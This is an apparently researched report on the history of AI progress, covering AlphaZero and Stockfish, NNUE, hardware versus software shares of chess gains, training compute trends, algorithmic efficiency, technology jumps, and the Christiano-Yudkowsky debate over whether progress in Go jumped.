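In the first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games, drew 72 and lost none. This score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's chips and examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought AlphaZero's result against Stockfish meant little. Doggers printed his objections in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. He objected that each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its methods for saving time for critical positions. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran on far more threads than anyone had properly tested, with much too little memory for storing positions. AlphaZero's chips were not for sale, so Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". He expected many more draws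 under normal conditions.

DeepMind played a longer match in 2018 that addressed most of these objections. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it did in the main engine championship, and ChessBase reports that it had 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, up from one. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score of 57.45% corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo points, not the 104 that ChessBase gives. AlphaZero also won matches against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong opening book.

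Silver and colleagues liken the speed of one of their chips to that of a high-end graphics card, so AlphaZero needed a supercomputer to train but not to play. But Stockfish can't use such chips and AlphaZero is slow without them, which makes the two hard to compare fairly. Testers still have this problem when they compare the two kinds of engine. Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, agrees with another tester that no fair configuration exists.

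At 50 Elo points a year, AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish equaled two years of progress in the first match and one year in the second. That version of Stockfish was already more than a year old by the second match, so the result hardly counts as a jump on the Elo scale.

### Leela Chess Zero and NNUE

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero. Romstad had suggested that an open-source project might reproduce it using volunteers' computers, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0) did so from 2018. Leela normally runs on a graphics card. According to the Stockfish team, by the time Stockfish 16 appeared in 2023, Leela was Stockfish's opponent in most finals of the major engine tournaments.

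In August 2020, Stockfish's developers kept its alpha-beta search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with a small neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers first developed NNUE for shogi, or Japanese chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the developers trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had already scored with a moderately deep search. The network therefore learns to estimate the result of such a search without running it.

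An efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) is fast because consecutive positions are almost identical. Each input records a simple condition, such as whether a white knight is on f3, and each unit in the first layer adds up the weights of the conditions that are true. With 30 pieces on the board, that could take 30 additions per unit. But when a knight moves from g1 to f3, only two inputs change, so the program subtracts one weight from each unit's stored sum and adds another. The later layers are small enough to recalculate each time. An ordinary processor can run the whole network without a graphics card.

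Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that Stockfish with the network could still examine more than 50 million positions a second, about half its previous speed. The lost speed should have set it back by a good part of a year's progress, given the usual 30 to 60 Elo points per doubling, but the better evaluation more than made up for this. On the same hardware, the new version was 93 points stronger in 60,000 very fast games on one thread and 89 points stronger in 40,000 somewhat slower games on eight threads, both with a margin of error of about two points. At 50 points a year, the gain from the network equals about 1.8 years of progress.

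The full release, Stockfish 12, was about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). At the average rate of progress, that gain would have taken 2.6 years. It took less than eight months, which makes it a jump of about two years. This estimate may be too high, because matches between versions of one engine tend to exaggerate gains. On the SSDF list, the record rating rose by only 44 points in 2020, slightly less than in an average year.

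The network's advantage over Stockfish's old evaluation function grew after its adoption. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, puts the old function about 250 points behind when the developers deleted it in August 2023. At the earlier rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken five years instead of three, but the developers had little reason to keep improving the old function once they stopped using it by default.

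The two approaches have since partly merged. The Stockfish team trained the networks of version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For version 19, it used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. This gives Stockfish some of the accuracy of a large, slow network in one small enough for a fast search.

### The rating lists up to 2026

The SSDF list, which ended in 2023, shows no lasting acceleration in chess ratings after neural networks arrived. Our World in Data's *Computer chess ability* (2026) takes its latest record ratings from this list.

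| Period (year-ends) | Record rating | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 |
| 2013 to 2019 | 3241 to 3529 | 48 |
| 2019 to 2023 | 3529 to 3586 | 14 |

The record rose by 96 points in 2018, its largest gain in any year after 2008. The new leader, Stockfish 9, still used a hand-written evaluation function. The slow progress at the end of the period may partly reflect a shortage of new tests, because the same version of Leela led the list at the end of both 2022 and 2023.

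Ratings on other lists also grew slowly. The leader of the CCRL blitz list had a rating of 3745 in July 2021. In May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 led the list with 3792 (CCRL, 2026). That is a gain of about 10 points a year, although the maintainers regularly recalculate the ratings and the two leaders may have used different numbers of processors. On the CEDR list, Stockfish gained only 24 points between versions 15.1 and 16.1, according to a blog post on its progress (*Stockfish*, 2024).

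The developers' own tests show much larger gains, of up to 50 points for version 16, 46 each for versions 17 and 18, and 44 for version 19, released in 2026. Together that is at most 186 points in a little over four years, or about 42 a year. But each new version mainly played its predecessor, and such tests can greatly exaggerate progress. Between versions 3 and 13, for example, they showed a gain of 631 points, while CCRL found 379.

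Elo may also be the wrong scale for this period. The Stockfish team says version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 with roughly the same quality. That is 2.6 doublings in about three years, or 0.8 a year. For the eight years before 2021, an experiment described below found five doublings, or 0.6 a year. The tests were too different for a close comparison, but they don't suggest that software progress slowed. Measured by computing power saved, it may have sped up slightly, even though yearly Elo gains shrank.

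The strongest engines have also become close in strength. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives standings for two chess variants that shuffle the starting positions of the pieces. In both, fewer than 65 rating points separate the first engine from the tenth. In one, Fischer Random, Leela is 13 points behind Stockfish, within its margin of error of 21.

### Old engines on new machines

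Faster hardware and better software arrived together in chess, so their effects can't be separated from the record curve alone. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for an experiment to separate them. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* divides progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing measurement.

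Christiano proposed two matches between an old chess engine and a new one. Testers would run the first on the old engine's original hardware and find how little computing power the new engine needs to win. They would run the second on modern hardware and find how much extra power the old engine needs to catch up. Suppose the new engine wins the first match with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern computer's power in the second. In that case, software improved by a factor of 100 at playing on the old hardware, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from designing software for bigger machines.

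A LessWrong user called Hippke had already done something close to the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), he imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero had beaten, could search. He then worked out which year's processors could have searched each number of positions. Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on a home computer from 1994, a 486 running at 100 MHz. Three years later, Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. The modern program's advantage was equivalent to at most about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

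The advantage was smaller on even older machines, so some of the newer software's strength depends on a reasonably fast computer. Leela depended more on speed, needing about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a late-1990s processor. However, Hippke did not reduce the memory to match the old computers, and modern engines use a lot of memory. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's question pointed out that NNUE needs more memory than a 1997 computer had.

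In the second match, reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was much weaker but not by how much.

Hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power of Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Good home processors became about eight times as fast over those eight years, and Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when given eight times the computing power. Hippke divided this gain by the rating gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. He concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and software 50 to 70%.

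These shares probably overstate hardware's contribution. Both rating gaps come from games on equal hardware, so they measure software alone, and the hardware gain should be added to them. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or 33%, on the CCRL figures, and for 23% on Stockfish's. Counting doublings gives hardware a similar share of 38%, with three doublings from hardware (a factor of eight) and five from software (a factor of 32). All these estimates rest on games of 30 seconds or less, and the balance could differ at tournament speed.

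Software contributed roughly 60 to 75% of the progress from 2013 to 2021, but nobody has measured how much of software's share came from adapting to bigger machines. Christiano still wanted a test using an old engine that could scale up on new hardware, with closer control of memory and endgame tables.

### Why chess jumped less than Go

AlphaGo's single-machine version was rated about 1,000 Elo points above the best earlier Go programs, while AlphaZero's lead in chess was 52 to 100 points. One likely reason, consistent with the account in *Learning to Play* (2026), is that chess programs already had good hand-written evaluation functions, which Go programs lacked. Chess programmers had also spent decades tuning their engines, and strong chess engines draw most of their games, which narrows the differences between their ratings.

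Frequent draws limit the rating lead that a match can show. In the 2018 match, 839 of the 1,000 games were drawn. If AlphaZero had won all of the other 161, its lead would have been 56 points instead of 52. Stockfish's tests of NNUE show the same effect. In the fast games, the network won 2.8 times as often as it lost. In the slower games on eight threads, it won 4.8 times as often as it lost, but draws rose from 45% to 61% and the measured gain fell slightly, from 93 points to 89.

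Shogi helps to separate the other reasons. DeepMind used the same method to train AlphaZero for shogi and matched it against Elmo, a champion program with the same kind of search as Stockfish. Shogi games are rarely drawn, and only two of the 100 games in the 2017 match were. The table shows the 2018 results, including matches in which AlphaZero had less time than its opponent. These matches are useful because the time handicap at which two programs score equally doesn't depend on how many games they draw.

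| | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's score | 57% | about 91% |
| Lead in Elo points | 52 | about 400 |
| Time handicap that makes the match even | between 10 and 30 times | about 100 times |

*AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed ahead of Stockfish with a tenth of its thinking time but fell behind with a thirtieth. In shogi, AlphaZero won 46% of games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time.

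The lead in shogi was almost eight times as large as in chess when measured in Elo points. It was about 6.6 doublings of thinking time in shogi and 3.3 to 4.9 in chess, so by this measure the shogi lead was between about a third larger and about twice as large. Draws therefore seem to explain most, but not all, of the difference between the two games.

The time handicap also gives another estimate of the jump in chess. From 2013 to 2021, hardware and software together gained about eight doublings, or one a year. At that rate, AlphaZero's lead was worth three to five years of progress, or two to four after subtracting the age of its opponent. The estimate is rough because the rate comes from Hippke's very short games, but it suggests a real, moderate advance that the Elo scale did not show.

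Shogi also shows that a usable evaluation function does not by itself keep the jump small, because Elmo had one and still lost by about 400 points. The function may still have made the jump smaller, since the lead in Go was more than twice as large, though that comparison involves different programs and much larger differences in hardware.

The effect of decades of tuning is harder to isolate. Chess engines had been better than any human for about ten years when AlphaZero appeared, while shogi engines had only recently beaten human champions. This could explain why AlphaZero's lead was larger in shogi, even when measured by thinking time. But shogi also has a bigger board, and captured pieces return to play, so the game may favour a neural network. A better test would match one network against chess engines from several decades, all on the same computer. Testers would first have to slow the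 network down until the old engines could win some games, as Rebel's 1,000 losses show.

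## How much of the progress came from more computing power and effort

So far, every curve has plotted records against time. But over the years researchers also used faster computers, more data and more people, and these inputs didn't always grow steadily. A sudden change in the rate of progress may therefore only reflect a change in how fast the inputs grew.

To see how much of the progress came from added inputs, researchers plot the scores against an input, usually computing power, instead of time. Suppose a system gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. If its makers double their computing power every two years, it gains 1.5 points a year. If they then start doubling it every four months, it gains 9 points a year. Progress over time suddenly becomes six times as fast, but the scores still lie on one straight line when plotted against the logarithm of computing power.

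If a break remains on the second chart, a better method is the more likely cause. The 2011 speech result is still a break when plotted against data, because the deep network made a third fewer errors than the Gaussian mixtures after training on about the same 300 hours of calls.

Staff time is the hardest input to measure. Grace points out that even when a chess program has a single author, nobody knows how many hours that person worked or how many ideas came from other people. She assumes that effort changes little over a few years, and that jumps in progress therefore probably have some other cause. Most later studies count only computing power and data.

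### Grace's six fields

Grace's 2013 report covers game playing, logic puzzles, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She concluded that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware, which would mean hardware accounted for half to two thirds of progress. In some fields, such as factoring, she could not separate the two. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, while computing power rose ten-thousandfold.

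Progress was mostly gradual and fairly smooth on a scale of years, partly because the measures are averages. In contests for programs that solve logic puzzles, overall performance rose by 5 to 15% a year, but the gains on single puzzles varied enormously. In a separate set of historical results, solving one puzzle took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. An Elo rating also averages over every kind of position that comes up in play, so a chess program could learn to handle one kind overnight and gain only a few points.

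Grace thinks her figures are probably optimistic, because people write about problems where progress has been fast. For example, a researcher had picked the historical puzzle results to show how much the programs had improved.

### Chess and Go against computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put computing power directly on the horizontal axis. For chess, they collected programs from 1957 to 2019 and used the number of positions each one examined per second. For Go, they used the arithmetic speed of the hardware from 1990 on, and asked developers for figures that nobody had published. Their line for chess is

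Elo rating = 1078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

so each tenfold increase in speed goes with a gain of 242 points. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second, for which the formula gives 2500, close to its actual rating of 2552. For Deep Blue's 200 million it gives about 3090, more than any of the estimates of its real strength, so the 1997 victory doesn't look like a leap on this chart either.

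In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with a gain of 246 rating points. Computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go ratings. Thompson and colleagues also found high shares in other fields, with 73 to 94% for the accuracy of temperature forecasts and 87% for predicting the shapes of proteins, although the protein figure is based on only five systems.

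Computing power "explains" chess ratings only in a narrow statistical sense. Programs got faster hardware and better software over the same sixty years, so the slope of a line fitted to ratings against computing power includes some of the effect of better software. The size of the slope suggests this happened. It is 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, while Grace's 2013 report gives only 30 to 60 points for doubling the number of machines. For doubling processor speed, she estimated just 0 to 30 points from one rating list's change of hardware, though chess forums usually assumed 60. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, or a little under half a doubling, which at 30 to 60 points per doubling is worth 14 to 28 points a year. The average gain in the same data was 37.6 points a year, so hardware's share would be between 37% and 74%. That range includes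 Grace's estimate of about half, but the share would be smaller if the lowest figures for processor speed are right. The steeper slope may still be right for the weak programs of the early decades, which gained more from each extra ply of search.

Thompson and colleagues also compared the change in rating from one program to the next with the change in computing power, which avoids the problem that two rising trends can correlate even if they are unrelated. In chess, the gain fell to 93 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with a standard error of 55, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. In Go, the gain was 209 points, and computing power explained 24% of the variation. This test could understate the effect, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. They argue that computing power causes the improvement, since engineers test its effect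 before they buy more of it and owners have paid heavily for it. That is convincing evidence that computing power helps, but it doesn't show how much.

Other estimates of how much hardware and software contributed to progress in chess also disagree. A 2022 analysis by Tom Adamczewski found hardware about twice as important as software, while the re-runs of old engines suggest that software contributed 60 to 75% of the gains from 2013 to 2021.

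Positions per second is a poor measure of computing power for engines with large neural networks. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions a second, for which the formula gives a rating of about 2260, yet it beat Stockfish. AlphaZero did far more arithmetic for each position, and the measure also leaves out the computing power used in training.

Go programs' ratings vary too much around the study's trend line for computing power to show whether AlphaGo broke from the trend. The study uses the European Go Federation's 100 points per rank, so a tenfold increase in computing power is worth about two and a half ranks. At that rate, AlphaGo's lead of about 5.3 stones over earlier programs corresponds to about 140 times the computing power, which its largest version may well have had. But individual programs are typically about 400 points, or four ranks, off the line. The study also gives AlphaGo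 Zero 5135 points, which would be 22 ranks above the highest professional rank on the federation's scale, so the newest ratings seem to come from a different scale.

### The computing power needed to match AlexNet

For neural networks, researchers can also measure progress by how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed score. For *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown trained newer image classifiers until each matched AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, and counted the arithmetic operations. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times fewer operations than AlexNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer, because it went through the photographs 22 times less often and did half as much arithmetic each time. The required computing power therefore halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware following Moore's law, the rule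 that chips double in power every two years, would have improved 11-fold.

The exact gain in efficiency depends on details such as how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs, and the gain would have been 30-fold if its makers had stopped there. Efficiency improved faster in translation, where the transformer matched the first Google network of 2014 three years later with 61 times less computing power.

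This method starts with AlexNet, so it cannot measure the jump of 2012. Hernandez and Brown point out that the first method to reach a new capability may need far less computing power than scaling up the previous method would, and they guess that the reduction could be a factor of 100 or more. Nobody has measured how large a classifier with hand-designed features would have had to be to match AlexNet, or whether any size would have been enough.

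*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fits a statistical model to published ImageNet results. The model predicts accuracy from the computing power used in training, the number of training images and the year, which serves as a proxy for better algorithms. Dividing the gains among these factors is tricky because the effect of each depends on the others. Suppose a better algorithm alone raises accuracy from 60% to 66%, more computing power alone raises it to 64%, and the two together raise it to 76%. The algorithm adds 6 points if it is counted first and 12 if it is counted second. The paper averages over all possible orders, which in this example attributes 9 points to the algorithm and 7 to computing power.

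The table shows some of their results. The later systems are all neural networks, and the largest ones trained on far more photographs than the contest supplied.

| From | To | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Across all the paper's comparisons, algorithms account for 25 to 70% of the improvement and computing power for roughly 30 to 50%. Algorithms mattered more in the early years. The paper estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed every nine months, with a plausible range of 4 to 25 months. In its model, the halving time also depends on the target accuracy. It is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on the first guess, but less than one month for 88%, which early networks could hardly have reached at any size.

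Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that algorithms improved at a constant rate because they had too little data to estimate a separate rate for each year. Their results therefore divide up the total improvement after 2012 but are not evidence that algorithms improved smoothly.

### Innovations that need large computers

A steady rate of algorithmic progress could come from many small improvements or a few big ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked into this for language models, which now lead in translation. It started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

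One study removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

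The researchers then trained networks of different sizes and found that one gain, from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, grew with scale. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory along. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If this trend is extended to the computing power that a typical notable model used in 2023, which is far less than the largest models used, the gain is a factor of 352. A second change, a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

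One invention can look like years of steady progress if its advantage grows with computing power. The transformer appeared in 2017, but its advantage kept growing as developers used more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern networks improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but does not improve when compared with ordinary transformers. This could also explain why the regime shifts in speech recognition and translation were mainly changes in the rate of progress, since a method that gains more from each extra unit of data or computing power starts out close to the existing method and then pulls ahead.

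The evidence from the five fields is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers gained more from scale than LSTMs did, but also one of translation in which the type of network made little difference to the rate of improvement. Their own largest network had only 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The estimated total has also fallen by about half from an earlier figure of 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses, although the part that does not depend on scale is 2.6 in both versions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from models' test scores, had too little data to check for an effect of scale.

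Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large computers. As an extreme case, they describe a world in which

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used in training. If both are 10, capability is 100, and raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows too. But they also suggest that the cause may run the other way. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers, and had little reason to look for methods that nobody could yet run. The historical figures then say less about what researchers would find if computing power stopped growing.

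### Training runs after 2012

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since about 2012, rising 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. Better chips contributed to the faster growth, but the main reason was that researchers learned to use many chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

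The table shows estimates for systems from the earlier sections, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Most of the figures are OpenAI's and could be off by a factor of two or three. The figure for Google's 2016 system is rougher, and the figure for AlphaGo Zero comes from *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

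| Year | System | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 0.0058 | 1 |
| 2014 | Montreal's translation network with attention | 0.018 | 3 |
| 2014 | Google's first translation network | 0.09 | 16 |
| 2015 | ResNet | 0.12 | 20 |
| 2016 | Google Translate's new networks | 79 | 14,000 |
| 2017 | Transformer | 0.089 | 15 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 1,860 | 320,000 |

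The steep growth in inputs seems to have followed the first jumps. The 2011 speech result came before that growth, and AlexNet came at its very start, trained on two graphics chips in under a week. According to OpenAI, researchers typically used one to eight chips until 2014, and tens only after that. Attention and the transformer also came from fairly small training runs. AlphaGo and Google Translate's new networks came during the years of rapid growth, so more of their lead could come from computing power.

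It is not certain whether the jumps or the growth in computing power came first, because OpenAI's estimates for the years before 2012 are accurate only to within a factor of ten, and its detailed series begins with AlexNet. Graphics chips had become cheap and powerful before 2012, mainly because of video games. This probably helped cause the jumps, but it doesn't show up in a chart of training runs until researchers start using the chips.

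Carey calculated in July 2018 that no company or government could afford to continue the new trend for more than 3.5 to 10 years, because the cost of the largest run, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Growth in computing power seems to have slowed. Gundlach and colleagues use a rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, compared with more than 11 times a year at OpenAI's pace, though the two figures cover different sets of models.

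### Inputs that follow success

Adjusting for computing power and effort can make a jump in progress disappear without making it any easier to predict. People buy more computers once a method has started to work, so the jump may have caused the growth in computing power that seems to explain it.

Go shows most clearly how spending on computers rose after new methods had shown promise. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the cost of the computers used for Go programs peaked in 2008, after MoGo's makers had adopted Monte Carlo tree search and moved to supercomputers, and again in 2016 with AlphaGo, after much smaller networks had learned to predict expert moves. In chess, by contrast, spending peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and fell once Kasparov had lost. Success also attracted investment and staff to AI. Hernandez and Brown report that yearly private investment in AI start-ups rose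 from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think this probably helped to keep algorithms improving.

A forecaster in 2005 could not have used the line for Go. Extra processor power hardly helped Go programs at the time, so a line through the data available then would have been much flatter. The slope of 246 points per tenfold increase depends on programs that came after the change of method. The forecaster would also have had to know that a large company would use hundreds of graphics chips on the problem, which was about as hard to foresee as the jump itself.

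The same problem can distort estimates of how much algorithms improved. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that laboratories choose how much data and computing power to use after testing their algorithms in small experiments. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, a statistical model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because they are already ahead, the model overestimates it. In his simulations, algorithms improved by 45% a year, but the estimate was 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second. The size of the errors depends on his assumptions. His rough comparison with controlled experiments suggests that the language-model estimate behind the factor of 22,000 overstates the yearly rate of progress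 about ninefold, although the two sets of results could differ for other reasons.

Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers decide in advance how much computing power each algorithm gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran tests of this kind. The comparison of two speech recognisers trained on the same calls controlled the data in a similar way. Such experiments can show whether a new method is better at a given size and, if researchers run them at several sizes, whether its lead grows with size.

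Computing power is a better basis for forecasts when it grows for reasons unrelated to the task. For decades, chip makers improved ordinary processors for reasons unrelated to chess, and chess programs benefited on a fairly regular schedule. Forecasts based on computing power therefore gave similar dates to forecasts based only on the passage of time. After 2012, the budgets for training neural networks depended on how well the networks were doing, so a forecaster had to predict the method's success before predicting how much computing power it would get.

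## What could be seen before the jumps

If spending on neural networks followed their successes, forecasters needed an earlier sign of a coming success. The most useful sign was a new method improving quickly on the task, or on an easier version of it, while still behind the record. Plateaus, new datasets and low investment were less reliable signs, and none showed how large a jump would be. These conclusions rest on few cases, and an earlier attempt to find a pattern in the same fields soon failed.

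### An early pattern that failed

A 2017 survey of AI performance, written before AlphaGo Zero appeared, compared records from before and after the arrival of deep learning. It found jumps in image and speech recognition but none in chess, Go or most language tasks. Chess ratings had risen in a roughly straight line apart from the 2008 step, and the 2015 chess network Giraffe was rated only 2412, about the level of engines from the late 1990s. On AlphaGo, the survey followed Brundage's argument about hardware and data. The first neural networks tested on choosing the sentence that answers a question, in 2014, were not much better than the best systems of 2013. The evidence on translation was unclear, because human raters strongly preferred Google's new networks but BLEU scores from different contests showed no trend.

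The survey originally also described progress in image recognition as slowing down, but this claim was later withdrawn because gains in percentage points must shrink as accuracy nears 100%. Measured by the negative logarithm of the error rate, progress was roughly linear from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

These results tentatively suggested that deep learning suits pictures and sounds better than games and language. That explanation fitted nearly every case then available, but AlphaGo Zero and the transformer contradicted it before the end of the year. Several explanations can fit so few cases equally well, which is also a problem for the table of signs later in this section.

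### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts examined 38 technology trends and found that 12 (32%) had at least one jump that stood out clearly from the earlier trend and equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The share for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, such jumps came only about once per thousand years on average, though they contributed 14% of all progress.

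None of the jumps in the five AI fields was close to a century ahead of its trend, so these rates are less useful here than what the jumps had in common.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in this rate, and in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. The researchers conclude that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, although they call this a quick observation that someone should check. Speech recognition, image classification, translation and Go fit the pattern, since all four improved faster after neural networks became the main method.

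Although 14 of the 15 changes of pace came with a jump, the 38 trends had 88 jumps of ten years or more, so many jumps probably left the yearly rate of progress much as it was. The chance that a jump will be followed by faster progress is therefore probably well below 14 in 15.

Jumps were also more common in trends that changed shape. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had jumps, compared with about half of the 20 that kept one shape. Part of this is circular, because a jump can itself change a curve's shape, so a forecaster can use this sign only if the shape changed before the jump. In AI, chess is the best example of a curve that kept its shape, and neural networks caused only a small jump in it.

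The number of jumps differed most clearly by what a trend measured. Sixteen trends tracked a feature that was desirable but not the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. These had 73 jumps, an average of 4.6 each. Six others tracked something close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton one person could clean of seeds in a day. These had two jumps in total. Shipbuilders were not trying to break the size record every year, so one engineer who wanted an enormous ship could break it by a wide margin.

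Elo ratings and error rates are more like the second group, since researchers are trying to improve them. Six trends are weak evidence, but they suggest that records jump less when many people are trying to break them.

### The rocket example

AI Impacts' researchers think that people could have predicted one of the largest jumps in their collection, which was in the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes held this record until 1957, and the record-setting aircraft of 1945 averaged 288 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when the engine cuts out. To cross the Atlantic at all, it has to travel at about 7,000 knots.

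Any missile with enough range to enter this record had to be fast, so the first one was bound to beat aeroplanes by thousands of knots. The Soviet R-7 did so at about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend. Rocket speeds had been rising faster than aeroplane speeds, and anyone who followed both could have predicted the jump and its minimum size while aeroplanes still held the record.

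A faster-improving method can make the record jump if some threshold keeps it out of the record until it is far ahead. Without the threshold, the record only starts rising faster. Suppose the old method scores 1,000 points and gains 50 a year, while a new method scores 400 and gains 200. If both are entered every year, the new method catches up after four years, at 1,200 points, and the record then rises four times as fast. But if nobody enters the new method until year six, it scores 1,600 points against the old method's 1,300. The record jumps by 300 points, which would have taken the old method six years to gain.

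Some of the differences between the AI fields depend on whether researchers published results for a new method while it was still behind. Translation researchers tested neural networks on standard contest texts during that period, and the best scores mostly began to improve faster without a sudden jump. In image classification, networks had won contests with simpler pictures, but the ImageNet winners of 2010 and 2011 used hand-designed features, and the record jumped when a strong network entered. DeepMind did not publish AlphaGo's results until January 2016, when the program was already well ahead of other Go programs.

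The timing of these jumps depended partly on when research teams decided to enter a contest or publish their results. Outsiders could not see those decisions, which are much harder to predict than the date a missile will have enough range, which a forecaster can calculate.

### The dispute over AlphaGo

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, debated whether such AI would arrive gradually or suddenly. AlphaGo was one of their main historical examples. The transcripts contain two quite different accounts of why progress in Go jumped (Yudkowsky and Christiano; Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined them in the second transcript.

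Christiano's explanation is that very few people had put serious effort into Go programs. If a single programmer holds the record, a large laboratory can make many improvements that the programmer never had time for, and the record jumps by a few years' worth of progress. Each new idea adds less when many well-funded teams are already competing, because they have found the easy improvements. He expected Go ratings to look fairly smooth when plotted against research spending, though he said he did not know the details.

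A forecaster can check this explanation beforehand by counting the people and money devoted to a problem. It also fits AI Impacts' finding that records jump less when improving them is the main goal. Go, with its one- or two-person teams, had a larger jump than chess, where programmers had tuned their engines for decades.

Christiano also tried to calculate how far ahead of trend DeepMind's Go programs had been. He began by arguing that people overestimated the surprise and that AlphaGo was only slightly early, then put its successor five or six years ahead. When he switched to Elo ratings, he found that the successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of trend. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated ratings, his best guess was about ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for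 a moderate jump.

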